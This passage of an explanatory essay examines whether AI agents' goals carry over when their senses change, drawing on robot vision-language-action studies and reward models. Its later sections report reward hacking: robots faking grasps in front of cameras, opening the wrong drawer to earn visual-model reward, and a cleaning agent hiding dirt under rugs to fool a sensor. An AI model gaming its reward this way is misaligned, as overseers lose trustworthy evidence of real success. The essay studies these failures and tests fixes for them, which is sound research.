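These numbers assume that the mistakes are independent. If someone has put a stone on the scale, all ten readings will contain the same mistake. And if the same person might fool both instruments, the apricot no longer explains everything the instruments' readings have in common, so it fails the first condition.

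The theorem also applies only where the two models predict the same observations. If engineers replace the camera with a microphone, the old model may predict nothing about sounds. The guarantee can then cover only what both models still describe, such as two batches of readings from the scale. Someone who goes blind is better off than this example suggests, because she keeps several senses that she already used to perceive her kitchen and her children.

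### Goals that fail the conditions

A goal of making the camera show an apricot fails the second condition. Other instruments can make the agent almost certain that the apricot is there, but the camera would still be wrong one time in ten. The agent will therefore have at least 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the camera's next reading, however many other instruments it consults. If the camera is removed, the goal can no longer be achieved.

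Some world goals also fail to carry over, because the things they concern leave little or no evidence elsewhere. If a woman wants to recover a ring that her grandmother buried, and no letter or map records the place, the only evidence of its location is in the patch of ground where it lies. The exact arrangement of atoms in a tree is a similar case, since no part of the tree reveals the rest. A person who hides misery behind a convincing smile may leave no trace of it that anyone else can see. A goal about ghosts also fails if ghosts don't exist, since there are then no traces of them to find.

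If the conditions aren't met, the goal may still carry over, but this is no longer guaranteed. The woman can go on wanting her ring through any number of changes to her senses, because a ring in the ground is easy to describe in most models. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that another model will track the ring's location.

Everyday concepts are harder to classify. Stools, office chairs and aeroplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on each, and it isn't obvious which two parts of the world would each reveal that. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticises research on natural latents for having too few worked examples and connecting them too loosely to the mathematics. That criticism seems fair, because examples such as a gas and a biased coin are very different from a concept like a child's happiness.

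Wentworth and Lorell have some evidence that different minds often arrive at the same concepts. Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have a short list of things it might mean. Researchers also find structures in AI systems that seem to represent concepts people recognise. This evidence makes it plausible that many goals would survive a new world model, but doesn't show which ones.

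### People as proof that it can be done

De Blanc suggested studying how people deal with changes in their own models of the world. People know their dogs only through sight, sound, touch and smell, but they care about the dogs themselves, and they don't stop when they learn that dogs are made of atoms. The alignment researcher Alex Turner and his colleagues argue from facts like these that a mind must be able to start with crude inborn rewards and end up caring about something beyond its senses. A person's genes can't contain a description of a particular dog, yet a child who grows up with one will probably come to value it for its own sake. Turner and his colleagues think researchers should find out how this happens, much as engineers learned from the aerodynamics of birds without evolving a bird.

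How much this says about AI systems depends partly on how people came to be this way. Evolution may have favoured people who cared about the world, even if most agents trained by reward come to care about the reward. One critic illustrates this with a probability of 0.8 that people would have turned out as they did even in that case. The fact that people care about the world would then multiply the odds that reward-trained agents generally do by at most

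1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25.

A defender of the argument guessed 0.2, which would allow a factor of up to 5. The defender reasoned that someone who cared only about the pleasant feelings of parenthood would usually look after a child just as well, so evolution had little to select between. But such a person might not die for the child, and some parents do. That makes 0.2 seem rather low, though neither number is based on data.

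Critics also doubt that people's goals would stay stable if people could change more. S.B. gained only one sense at 52, and he kept his memory, his hands, his wife and his interest in machines. Nobody has rebuilt a person's whole model of the world at once. Even a limited new ability can separate things that people used to want together. Contraception, for example, let people choose sex without having children, and people disagree about whether this changed what they valued or revealed it.

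A defender replies that someone who could choose among pills that changed her values, and knew what each would do, wouldn't take one that made her love killing. That is probably true, but it covers only changes people can foresee and refuse. The villager didn't know the microscope would change her idea of clean water.

Other people help keep a person's goals steady too. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that social norms and institutions do not constrain AI systems as they do people. If a father lost interest in his children after an operation, his family would soon object. The human cases may therefore make a mind's goals seem more stable than they would be without other people's influence.

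Critics who accept that the human mechanism exists point out that nobody can tell from this how to build it. They never doubted that a mind could care about the world. The hard part is making an AI system care about the particular thing its designers choose. A child who grows up with a dog usually loves it, but nobody specified that goal in advance, and if the dog bites, the child may come to fear it. Byrnes's account of how reward gives value to concepts is one candidate for the mechanism, but it relies on inborn circuits, and engineers would have to build a substitute for them.

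A concept may also translate well without being the one the agent is pursuing. In the apricot example, someone could learn from either a video of the observer's hand or the sound of the click that she had pressed the button, so a button press may meet both of Wentworth and Lorell's conditions as well as the apricot does. Their theorem can help show that both concepts will have counterparts in a new model, but it can't show which one the agent is pursuing.

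Looking inside the agent may not settle this either. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) tests methods that break a neural network's internal activity into separate features. Each feature usually responded to only one concept, but changing a feature's activity often altered several concepts at once. Engineers might therefore turn up a feature that responds only to apricots and also change how the system treats plums. A system could also have a good concept of an apricot that would fit into other world models, and still have the button as its goal.

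## Robot policies whose cameras or inputs are changed

Researchers can deliberately change a robot's senses and repeat the experiment as often as they like, which they can't do with a person. Most of the recent experiments use vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that take camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the bowl" and output movements for a robot arm. The network is the robot's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions.

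A small change in camera angle can make a robot policy fail at tasks it usually completes, whereas a person can still pick up a cup after moving to another seat at the table. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *From Fixed to Free Cameras* that a model called π0 succeeded 65.3% of the time on simulated tasks seen from its training viewpoint. When they rotated the camera by 15 degrees, success fell to 6.3%, even though everything relevant was still in view.

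A robot that fails after its camera is moved may still have the skill. In *CoRe-VLA*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a later model, π0.5, on a real robot arm. It succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts with the camera in its usual place, but in only 4 of 30 after they moved the camera 1.6 metres. When they used software to redraw each image as it would have looked from the old position, the robot succeeded in 25 of 30 attempts without retraining.

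### Why a small turn does so much damage

The camera shows where things are relative to itself, but the arm moves relative to its own base. To get from one to the other, the policy has to rotate every movement:

movement of the arm = R × movement in the camera's view,

where R is the rotation between the camera and the base. π0 doesn't receive R as an input. Li and colleagues argue that because the camera stays in one place during training, the network absorbs R into its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It then goes on using the old R after the camera turns. A 40 cm reach would go 15 degrees off course and end

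2 × 40 × sin 7.5° ≈ 10 cm

from the cup.

This can't be the whole explanation, because a robot that keeps looking can correct a 15-degree error as it gets closer. *WARP-VLA* (2026) points out that moving a camera also changes how everything looks. Li and colleagues have evidence that this matters. They gave one version of their model the true camera position, so it always had the right R. At new viewpoints, it succeeded 52.3% of the time when its training viewpoints were 15 degrees apart, but 26.3% when they were 45 degrees apart.

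Policies also learn shortcuts that make them rely less on their cameras. In *ViewPACT*, Tu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that several policies relied heavily on readings of the robot's own position. Hiding these readings made the policies perform much worse, but retraining them on images alone recovered much of the lost performance. The images evidently contained most of the information the policies needed, but the policies hadn't originally learned to use it.

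### Competing remedies

Engineers can retrain the policy to cope with new viewpoints, or leave it alone and correct the images. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, retrained π0.5 on about 339,000 pairs of simulated images. Each pair showed the same moment from two cameras, so the right movement was the same for both. Training minimised

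error against the demonstrated movement + λ × (movement predicted from view 1 − movement predicted from view 2)²,

where λ sets how much disagreement between the views counts. Success with shifted cameras rose from 16.8% to 87.2%. The same images without the second term gave 79.8%, so most of the gain came from seeing more viewpoints. When the researchers made the second term compare images of different moments, success was only 25.8%. The network was then learning to ignore differences that mattered, such as where the cup was.

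Tu and colleagues instead trained their policy to locate the gripper and the relevant objects relative to the camera. In Li and colleagues' network, one part predicts the movement in the camera's coordinates and another estimates R from the image. Multiplying the two gives the movement of the arm. This helped on a real robot too, but success after a 15-degree rotation was still only 29.3%, compared with 16.0% for π0.

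Pan and colleagues' image-correcting software uses a camera that measures depth. It turns each image into a cloud of coloured points in space and draws the cloud from the old viewpoint, and a small network then cleans up the result. Without the clean-up, success after the 1.6-metre shift was 50%. *AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to draw the old view from ordinary images, without measuring depth.

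| Remedy | What it needs | Success after a camera change | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired views (Huang and colleagues) | Images of the same moments from several cameras | 16.8% | 87.2% |
| Locating objects (Tu and colleagues) | Known positions of objects and gripper during training | 37.4% | 78.4% |
| Estimating R (Li and colleagues) | Known camera positions during training | 33.2% | 51.4% |
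| Redrawing from ordinary images (Heo and colleagues) | Known camera positions during use | 45.0% | 92.5% |
| Redrawing with depth (Pan and colleagues) | A depth camera and its position during use | 13.3% | 83.3% |

Only the results in the last row come from a real robot, and the tests differ too much to rank the remedies by their scores. For example, Huang and colleagues hid the wrist camera's view, which other policies can use as a backup.

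*Homeward* (2026) objects that engineers have to repeat retraining for every family of policies, and that redrawing requires someone to measure the camera's new position or supply other equipment where the robot is used. *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a method that might avoid these problems by working out the camera's position from the robot itself, without changing the policy. But no software can redraw what the new camera can't see, such as a cup behind a box.

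Retraining a policy changes its weights, which might change its goal along with its skill. Redrawing is clearly better suited to studying goals because it leaves the weights, and any goal they contain, unchanged.

### A network that accepts its inputs in any order

An ordinary neural network needs each input in a fixed position, so swapping two sensor cables can be as bad as breaking them. In *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, Tang and Ha (2021) built a network that can adjust to such a swap by itself. They took inspiration from sensory substitution, including the tongue display.

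Each input goes to its own small module. The input may be a single sensor reading or a patch of an image, six pixels square. All the modules use the same weights, so no module is reserved for a particular sensor. Each one sends out two messages: a key, k, which depends on how its signal has been behaving, and a value, v, which carries the signal itself. An attention mechanism then pools the messages. It has a fixed list of queries, q, and for each one it calculates

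pooled message = Σ σ(q · k) × v,

where the sum runs over all the modules and σ converts the match between query and key into a weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one query matches signals that behave like a pole's speed. The module receiving the speed gets a weight of 0.9 and sends the value 5, while another gets a weight of 0.1 and sends 2. The pooled message is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7. If someone swaps the cables, each signal takes its key and value to the other module, and the sum is still 4.7.

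This only works if each module can identify the kind of signal it receives. Many readings from a walking robot's legs look alike, so each module also receives the robot's last action. If a reading changes just after the front left motor turns, it probably comes from the front left leg. Blind people used a similar clue when they panned a camera to interpret a pattern on their backs.

Tang and Ha tested the network on balancing a pole on a simulated cart, a task with five input readings. An ordinary network scored 593 on average, but only 38 when they shuffled its inputs. Tang and Ha's network scored 472 with the inputs in order and 471 with them shuffled. It still scored 461 when they added five channels of random noise. On a simulated four-legged robot, shuffling cut an ordinary network's score from 2,700 to 232, while theirs scored 2,576 with shuffled inputs.

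The modules need time to identify their signals. When Tang and Ha reshuffled the inputs every 500 steps, the pole-balancing score fell to 407, and when they reshuffled every 25 steps, it fell to 107. In the video game Pong, the network won by 21 points, the maximum, with one shuffle, but lost by about 20 when they reshuffled the patches of the screen every 25 steps.

People relearning a sense also use their own actions to work out what a signal means. But the network only has to recognise familiar signals in new places, whereas someone using a tongue display has to make sense of a new kind of signal. A closer human case is a repaired nerve, whose fibres may grow back to the wrong fingers. The network's weights also stay fixed, so it has to identify the signals afresh after each shuffle, while a person improves over weeks and keeps the improvement. The network can't adapt if someone shuffles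 its outputs, so that the command for one leg moves another. Tang and Ha think it would need feedback such as reward to do so.

Moving the network's inputs shouldn't change its goal, because once the modules have identified their signals, the layers that choose actions receive the same pooled messages as before. The network also adjusts without a reward, so a faulty reward couldn't train it to do something else.

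A general-purpose AI model may be able to adjust more flexibly. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra choose every movement of a robot in 42 simulated tasks, without any training for them. It succeeded 22.48% of the time, more than any of the 40 specialised policies on the public leaderboard, but did badly at tasks that needed precision. When a tube in one hand blocked a camera's view, the model moved the camera on the other arm to see. The researchers' instructions had recommended using an idle camera this way, so the model didn't work this out itself. In selected episodes with disturbances, it also revised its actions after seeing their effects. Revising actions like this is closer to what people do than accepting shuffled inputs is, but selected episodes don't show how often it happens or how it works.

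### From pictures to sound

Silva, Vasco and colleagues (2019), in *Playing Games in the Dark*, trained policies on images and then ran them on sound. They first recorded thousands of moments with both image and sound, and trained a network to give the image and sound of each moment similar codes. The policy then learned to act on the codes from images. When the researchers switched off the images, the sounds produced similar codes, so the policy could keep acting.

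In the simpler test, the policy had to swing up a pendulum whose tip gave off a tone. Running on sound, it scored −2.00, compared with −6.30 for random movements and −1.41 for a policy trained on sound from the start. In a shooting game, it won 36.1% of games on sound, while random play won 8.3%. The policy that used codes won 43.2% when it still had images, and a policy trained directly on images won 75%. Most of the gap between 75% and 36.1% therefore came from compressing the game into codes, and only a little from changing senses.

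The method requires recordings of both senses made at the same time, so it cannot help a robot whose camera fails before anyone has made them. The researchers used 20,000 paired samples for the pendulum and 32,000 for the game.

In *Transfer Learning Across Simulated Robots With Different Sensors* (2019), Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues transferred a skill between two simulated robots. The first learned to drive round a room using eight proximity sensors, and its policy then guided a second robot, whose own policy took only camera images as input. The second robot's reward still came partly from proximity sensors, and it lost a point whenever they detected a wall within 10 cm.

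### Relearning from reward alone

Byrd, Blevins and colleagues rely much more heavily on reward in *Reward as Observation* (October 2026). They trained a policy whose only inputs were its past rewards and actions, and used it to train a new policy after the observations had changed.

The policy works like the children's game of "warmer" and "colder". Suppose a robot's reward is e^(−d), where d is its distance from the goal in metres. At 2 metres the reward is 0.14. If the robot steps left and the reward rises to 0.37, it is now 1 metre away and should keep going. If the reward falls to 0.05, it went the wrong way. The robot needs a useful reward at every step, because a reward given only at the goal would leave it without guidance until it got there.

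Byrd and colleagues used this kind of policy to move a point to a target, balance a pole and drive a car. It scored 95% as high as policies that could observe the full state on the point task, 66% as high on the pole task and 70% as high on the driving task. It does worse when it has to infer more from a single number. It achieved 98.7% of the maximum reward in a one-dimensional version of the point task, but only 57.2% in a six-dimensional version.

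Changing the camera doesn't affect a policy that doesn't use images. One such policy, which had learned to drive in a game seen from above, could therefore drive in a three-dimensional version without retraining. The researchers then used it to teach a new policy that did use the three-dimensional images. As the new policy drove, the teacher supplied the action it would have taken at each step, and the new policy learned to imitate it. After 70,000 steps, the new policy's performance was close to the best possible, and it no longer needed the reward.

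All this depends on the reward staying correct, which Byrd and colleagues assume. The teacher's next action depends only on its history:

h = (reward 1, action 1, reward 2, action 2, ...).

The teacher must take the same action in any two situations that give it the same input history. If the robot is at the goal in one, and a fault falsely signals that it is in the other, the teacher can't distinguish them, even if the new camera shows the difference. Suppose the fault makes the reward peak 3 metres to the right of the goal. The teacher will drive there, and the new policy will learn to drive there by sight. Repairing the reward channel after training won't help, because the finished policy no longer uses it.

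Other methods can go badly wrong if someone supplies bad data, as Huang and colleagues' mismatched images show. But those methods learn from images, sounds or demonstrated movements that engineers can compare with one another, whereas Byrd and colleagues' teacher has no second source of information about success.

Measuring the reward also requires sensors. In the driving tasks, the reward depends on the vehicle's heading and its distance from a planned route, so a real robot would need some way to locate itself. When the reward isn't available, a network can estimate it from images. Byrd and colleagues trained such a network on 100,000 samples from the pole-balancing task, and the reward-based policy scored 736 using its estimates. A policy that needed estimates of the full state scored 189, no better than random actions, because the state's five numbers are harder to estimate than the single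 reward. But estimating the reward from images still depends on the new camera, and a misleading view can make the estimate wrong.

### Lost skill or a different goal?

A robot that fails after its senses change may have lost the ability to do the task, or it may be pursuing a different goal. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Langosco and colleagues' 2022 distinction between these failures of capability and failures of goals. Success rates don't distinguish the two, so researchers have to look at the errors.

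In Pan and colleagues' test, π0.5 failed in 26 of its 30 attempts after the 1.6-metre shift. It failed to complete any meaningful part of the task in only three of these, for instance because it moved erratically or fumbled a grasp. In the other 23, it handled an object competently but did the wrong thing. When told to open a basket's lid and then put a tape measure inside, it picked up the tape measure while the lid was still closed. When told to pick up the object closest to the basket, it instead took a cup in view of its wrist camera.

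The robot probably made these mistakes because it lacked information about the lid and the basket, not because its goal had changed. When the software restored the old view, the mistakes fell from 23 to four, even though the weights were the same. A goal stored in those weights couldn't have disappeared and come back. The robot probably relied on its wrist camera because that view hadn't changed. The pizza drone with the wrong map also lacked correct information.

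The robot may also never have had such a goal. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) suggests that a policy like this may blend movements it has learned to associate with particular images, without working out what to do from the instruction and the scene. *ProGAL-VLA* (Darabi and Trivedi, 2026) describes policies that largely ignore their instructions and follow visual cues. If π0.5 does this, the restored view only brought back the cue for opening the lid. Darabi and Trivedi propose making the system match each step of the instruction to a particular object before it acts, which at least gives the robot a target that doesn't depend on one camera angle.

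*LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a set of simulated tests with altered images and scenes, supports the suspicion that policies often repeat a routine. The policy π0.5 evidently depended less on seeing the target object than on everything being as usual. It still succeeded 93.4% of the time when the researchers covered part or all of the object in the images, but only 45.5% of the time when the task called for a different sequence of actions, such as opening a container that was usually already open.

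The point at which a robot fails can also help show whether its goal has changed. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) reports that after a camera change, one policy often struggled to approach its target, while another usually got close and then failed. The second pattern looks more like lost precision than a change of goal, but the first could be either.

### A decoy test

To find out whether a goal has changed, researchers need to check what a failing agent is achieving. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scores agents in simulated mazes on both the goal they were supposed to have and a likely substitute that training never rewarded. In one maze, a mouse uses keys to open chests. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier agents that had trained where keys were scarce and kept collecting every key when only half were useful. Such agents are competent, but they pursue keys beyond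 what they need to open chests.

The same idea can be applied to a change of senses by offering a choice. Imagine a robot that has learned, with an ordinary overhead camera, to put an apricot on a plate. Researchers set out an apricot and a small block with a photograph of an apricot on top, which that camera can't tell apart. They then replace the camera with one that measures only depth, so that the apricot is round and the block is flat. They offer the same choice before and after retraining the robot to use the new camera, and work out two numbers:

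skill = (apricots + blocks) ÷ all attempts

preference = apricots ÷ (apricots + blocks)

The table shows results that the researchers might get from 100 attempts at each stage. The last two rows are alternatives.

| Stage | Apricot | Block | Neither | Skill | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old camera | 47 | 47 | 6 | 94% | 50% |
| New camera, before retraining | 6 | 6 | 88 | 12% | 50% |
| After retraining, goal is the apricot | 84 | 6 | 10 | 90% | 93% |
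| After retraining, either object will do | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 50% |

In the second row the robot has lost its skill, and 12 choices are too few to show much about its goal. If it reliably chose apricots at that stage but blocks after retraining, the retraining would be more likely than the new camera to be the cause.

The retraining must therefore not teach the robot the preference the researchers are trying to detect, as rewarding it for choosing apricots over blocks would. They could instead use paired recordings from the two cameras, as Silva and colleagues did with images and sound, and leave the block out of the recordings.

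The last row could also mean that the robot can't tell the objects apart with its new camera. Asking it to pick up the block would help to settle this. If it does so reliably but still takes either object when told to fetch an apricot, it can tell them apart.

The objects should also be the same size, because in *EyeRobot 2.0* (2026) a policy that used a wrist camera often reached for the largest or most distinctive object in view. They should swap places at random, because a robot that always reaches to the left would otherwise seem to prefer whatever was there. *LIBERO-VPro*, which comes closest to this test, found that policies coped well with distractors that only looked like the target but failed when a distractor broke the familiar layout, for example by standing in the target's usual place. Those trials didn't change the camera or retrain the policy, so they can't show what a new sense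 does to a goal.

Passing the test shows only that the robot's goal isn't tied to the old camera. A wax apricot would look real on the depth camera too, so the researchers would need to repeat the test with a scale or another sensor that could distinguish wax from fruit.

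## Robots rewarded by what a camera shows

The robots in the previous section used cameras to decide how to move. A camera can also supply the reward, and a misleading view may then teach a robot to do the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example, from a project with DeepMind. A person watched pairs of short clips of a robot and picked the clip in each pair that came closer to the goal. A program inferred a reward function that would explain these choices, and the robot learned to score well on it. One robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned instead to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it.

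The trick works because a single camera records the direction of a point but not its distance. A point x to the side of the camera's centre line and z in front of the camera appears in the image at

position = f × x ÷ z,

where f depends on the lens. An object 20 cm to the side and 200 cm away therefore appears in the same place as a hand 10 cm to the side and 100 cm away. The developers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the human judges estimate depth.

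### Models that score robots from video

Judging clips takes a lot of people's time, so researchers increasingly use visual reward models, neural networks that take a video and an instruction and output a score. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two such models on 45,000 scored robot episodes to grade whole attempts from 1 to 5. Recordings of robots mostly show successes, so the researchers made extra examples of failure by pairing a video with the wrong instruction or cutting it short.

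In simulations of three tasks, reward models that were more accurate on unseen videos also produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Lee and colleagues concluded that accuracy on saved videos is a good predictor of how well training will go. But a reward model that is accurate on average can still make mistakes that a policy learns to exploit. *Robometer* (2026), which introduced a competing model of the same name, reports that RoboReward often gave high rewards to a robot doing the wrong task. In the same experiment, Robometer recognised 18 successes and didn't mistake any failures for successes.

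### The wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (October 2026) showed in *CRITICHACK* that Robometer has a similar weakness. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The arm already had a little skill, and in each training run it made another 5,040 attempts, which a visual reward model scored. The researchers checked what the arm had really done against the simulator's own record of the drawers, which the reward models were never given.

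| Reward used in training | Opened the middle drawer | Opened the upper drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% |
| Simulator's record of the task | 31.1% | 15.7% |

Training with Robometer raised the success rate, so checking success alone would have missed the problem. The problem also appeared on a real robot arm, where policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 8.3% before training.

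Robometer would have passed an accuracy check too. Given a random success and a random failure from before training, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, barely better than guessing. The overall figure was higher because most failures achieved very little and were easy to recognise.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that rewards high scores but penalises moving too far from the starting policy:

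new frequency of an attempt ∝ old frequency × e^(score ÷ β).

A smaller β means stronger training. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong drawers and 0.32 for all attempts together, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. If every attempt received the average score of its group and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong drawers from 14% to 23%. The measured figures were 27% and 25%. An error can therefore become more common even if it scores lower than success, as long as it scores higher than the attempts it replaces, which here were mostly low-scoring failures.

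Stronger training can also lower the success rate. In one version of the experiment, training could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that shaped the arm's movements. When one method concentrated on the highest-scoring patterns, the arm opened the wrong drawer more often and the right one less often.

When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores for opening the middle one. It apparently detected that a drawer was being opened, but not whether it was the drawer named in the instruction. If the arm learned a goal from this reward, that goal may have been to open either drawer, which is a goal about the world but not the one the researchers intended.

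### A check and a repair

The formula suggests a check that researchers can do before training. They run the starting policy, label its attempts, and see whether wrong-object attempts score higher than the ones they would replace. This takes between 120 and 512 attempts. The check's predictions were correct in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and seven of them were made in advance. In one task, the arm had to stack a bright red cube beside a decoy of nearly the same colour. The check identified one of three arrangements as risky. Training with Robometer raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. However, researchers can only label an error they have already thought of.

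The researchers also tested a fix. After each attempt, they copied the simulator's state, put every object that the instruction didn't name back where it had started, and had Robometer score new images of the result. Opening the upper drawer then earned no reward, because the new images showed it closed. With this fix, the arm opened the middle drawer 31.3% of the time and the wrong one 16.0% of the time, about as good as training on the simulator's record. In the risky stacking arrangement, the arm no longer built wrong stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%.

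This repair needs a simulator that can redraw the scene, although the resulting policies also did well on the real arm. It wouldn't have helped with the 2017 robot, because the new images would still have shown the hand in front of the object. A simpler rule that gave no reward if any other object moved failed on the drawer task, because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

### High scores without success

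Luo and colleagues' arm could already do the task occasionally. In *SOLE-R1* (March 2026), Schroeder, Weng and colleagues tried a harder test. Their robots started with random movements, and their only reward was a model's score. The test covered 40 tasks, in four simulators and on a real arm. The team's own model, also called SOLE-R1, describes what has changed in the video before it estimates progress. Robots trained with it succeeded at least half the time on 24 tasks. Robots trained with GPT-5 reached that level on seven tasks, and those trained with Gemini 3 Pro on five. Newer general-purpose models have since overtaken both.

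For each task, the researchers compared perceived success, the highest progress the model had reported, with true success, the highest real reward the robot had earned. With the general-purpose models, many of the failures combined high perceived success with true success near zero. When SOLE-R1 failed, both were usually low. The researchers also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and gave each failure one main cause:

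| Main error by the reward model | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported success that the images contradicted | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Couldn't tell an object's state from an incomplete view | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Gave credit because things looked nearly right | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

A general-purpose model might mistake a blocked view for a lifted object, or a hand near an object for a grasp. The robots learned to arrange the camera or the objects in ways that caused these mistakes, much as the 2017 robot did with human judges. One hundred attempts is a small sample to divide among several models, and the reviewers were judging their own model against its competitors. But the gap in the first row is large and is consistent with the comparison of perceived and true success.

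Showing a reward model real failures seems to help. When Schroeder and colleagues left real failed attempts out of SOLE-R1's training, robots exploited the model much more easily. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) found that three leading reward models gave too much credit to behaviour that was unsafe or only looked successful, and that even a modest amount of real failure data reduced these errors. But a reward model that scores cautiously may give a robot too little to learn from. SOLE-R1 tends to give low scores when it is unclear whether the robot is holding an object, so a robot that is close to succeeding may not be rewarded for its progress.

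Another remedy leaves the model alone and rewrites its instruction. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, describe a simulated robot that collected more and more reward for assembling a nut without ever completing the task. They used between three and ten demonstrations to test new wordings of the instruction, and scored each wording by

share of non-successes rejected + 0.01 × share of successes recognised.

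The small weight on the second part makes false rewards the main concern, but it also means that a useless wording can score highest. A wording that makes the model reject everything scores 1.00, while one that recognises every success but wrongly accepts 2% of non-successes scores 0.98 + 0.01 = 0.99, although it is far more useful. The researchers therefore repeat the search from several starting points and keep the best result. The chosen wordings improved learning in simulation and worked on a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot. But the wording is fixed before the robot starts to learn, so it can't adapt if the robot finds a new way to earn false rewards.

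### Hidden and added views

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots. Up to three cameras filmed each attempt. People labeled what happened using the views that showed it, and separately noted whether each view showed enough to judge the task. The researchers could therefore test a model on different views of the same event.

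A worse view made 24 of 26 models less accurate at judging whether the robot was making progress. In one successful attempt, the robot put the object down outside its wrist camera's view. Most of the models whose scores the researchers plotted scored the attempt much lower from that camera than from the front.

Models can also credit a robot with progress when the camera doesn't show the task. Liang and colleagues took 22 videos that showed no evidence of the task, gave general-purpose models two successive images and asked whether the second was closer to the goal. Six of the seven models reported progress between 55% and 99% of the time, partly because they were told to answer yes or no even if the evidence was unclear. When the same models scored all the images in a video together, their scores hardly changed over the video, which is a more sensible response to seeing nothing. But they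 couldn't report that the view was inadequate in either set-up, and neither could the specialised reward models.

A clear view doesn't help if the model fails to compare it with the instruction. When a robot puts an object in the wrong place, its progress score should fall. The general-purpose models detected between 4% and 35% of these mistakes when comparing pairs of images, and at most 6% when scoring whole videos. None of the specialised models detected more than half. The models responded much more clearly when a robot dropped something, because a drop looks like a setback. A careful placement looks like progress unless the destination is checked, which is also why the wrong drawer could earn a reward.

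Extra cameras often help models judge a robot's progress. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.635 at judging rises and falls in progress from one camera and 0.727 from three. A perfect score is 1, and always answering "progress" scores about 0.47. But a model that received the views as tiles in a single picture didn't improve. The specialised models' results also depended on which camera the researchers listed as the main one.

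How a model combines camera views also matters. *AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adapted Robometer to estimate progress on a scale from 0 to 1. In a cube-stacking task, the average error was 0.140 with one camera and 0.145 when estimates from two cameras were averaged. The error fell to 0.046 when the model processed both views together and was also given the cameras' positions. From some angles, a cube on top of another can look like a cube behind it, and averaging a wrong estimate with a right one still leaves an error.

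Both of these experiments with extra cameras used recorded attempts. They show that more views can improve a model's judgment, but not how accurate that judgment would remain if a robot were learning from the model's mistakes.

### When a new sensor closes a loophole

Luo and colleagues' rule helps predict what a new sensor would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 2017 robot's fake grasp scores 0.9 from the front camera and 0.1 from a new side camera, which shows the gap, and that the robot's average attempt scores 0.3. If the reward is the average of the two cameras' scores, the fake gets 0.5, which is still above 0.3, so training will make it more common. If the reward is the lower score, the fake gets 0.1 and should die out. If the reward is the higher score, the fake still gets 0.9, and the new camera may lead to other fakes, because any attempt that looks successful from either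 camera will earn a high reward.

Taking the lower score could also discourage real grasps, because a grasp that the arm happens to hide from the side camera might score only 0.1. If the designers told the system to ignore any blocked camera, the robot could block the side camera so that the score for its fake grasp came from the front camera alone. Withholding credit for what no camera can confirm is safer, though it slows learning, as SOLE-R1's caution does.

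A new sensor therefore closes a loophole when it can distinguish a faked result from a real one, its readings can lower the reward, and it is in place while the robot is still learning from that reward. It is more likely to open a loophole when the robot controls what the sensor shows. A wrist camera, for example, gives a close view of a grasp, but the robot changes that view whenever it moves its arm.

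### Dirt under a rug

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a case simple enough to work through by hand. A cleaning robot moves around a grid of 25 squares, with four dirty squares and one that holds a bin. It can vacuum up one load of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover dirt with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, excluding the bin's square. The count starts at 20 and can reach 24. The true reward is the number of loads that reach the bin.

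In October 2026, Osei reported that an agent trained on the sensor's count finished with a count of 23 and a true reward of 0. It had covered two dirty squares. The count had risen by three, so the agent presumably also picked up a load that it never delivered. But in Osei's separate tally, the count rose by only two, so one of these figures is probably wrong.

Osei then trained a second agent with a penalty of 2 for each rug and for any load still undelivered at the end. Covering dirt now earned 1 − 2 = −1, while picking up a load and delivering it still earned 1. This agent also reached a count of 23, but it used no rugs and delivered two of the four loads. The results follow an exact rule:

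rise in the count = loads delivered + penalised acts.

For the second agent, this is 3 = 2 + 1. The agent used no rugs, so the one penalised act must have been a load it was still carrying at the end, even though Osei describes the final policy as free of abandoned loads. It left the fourth square dirty.

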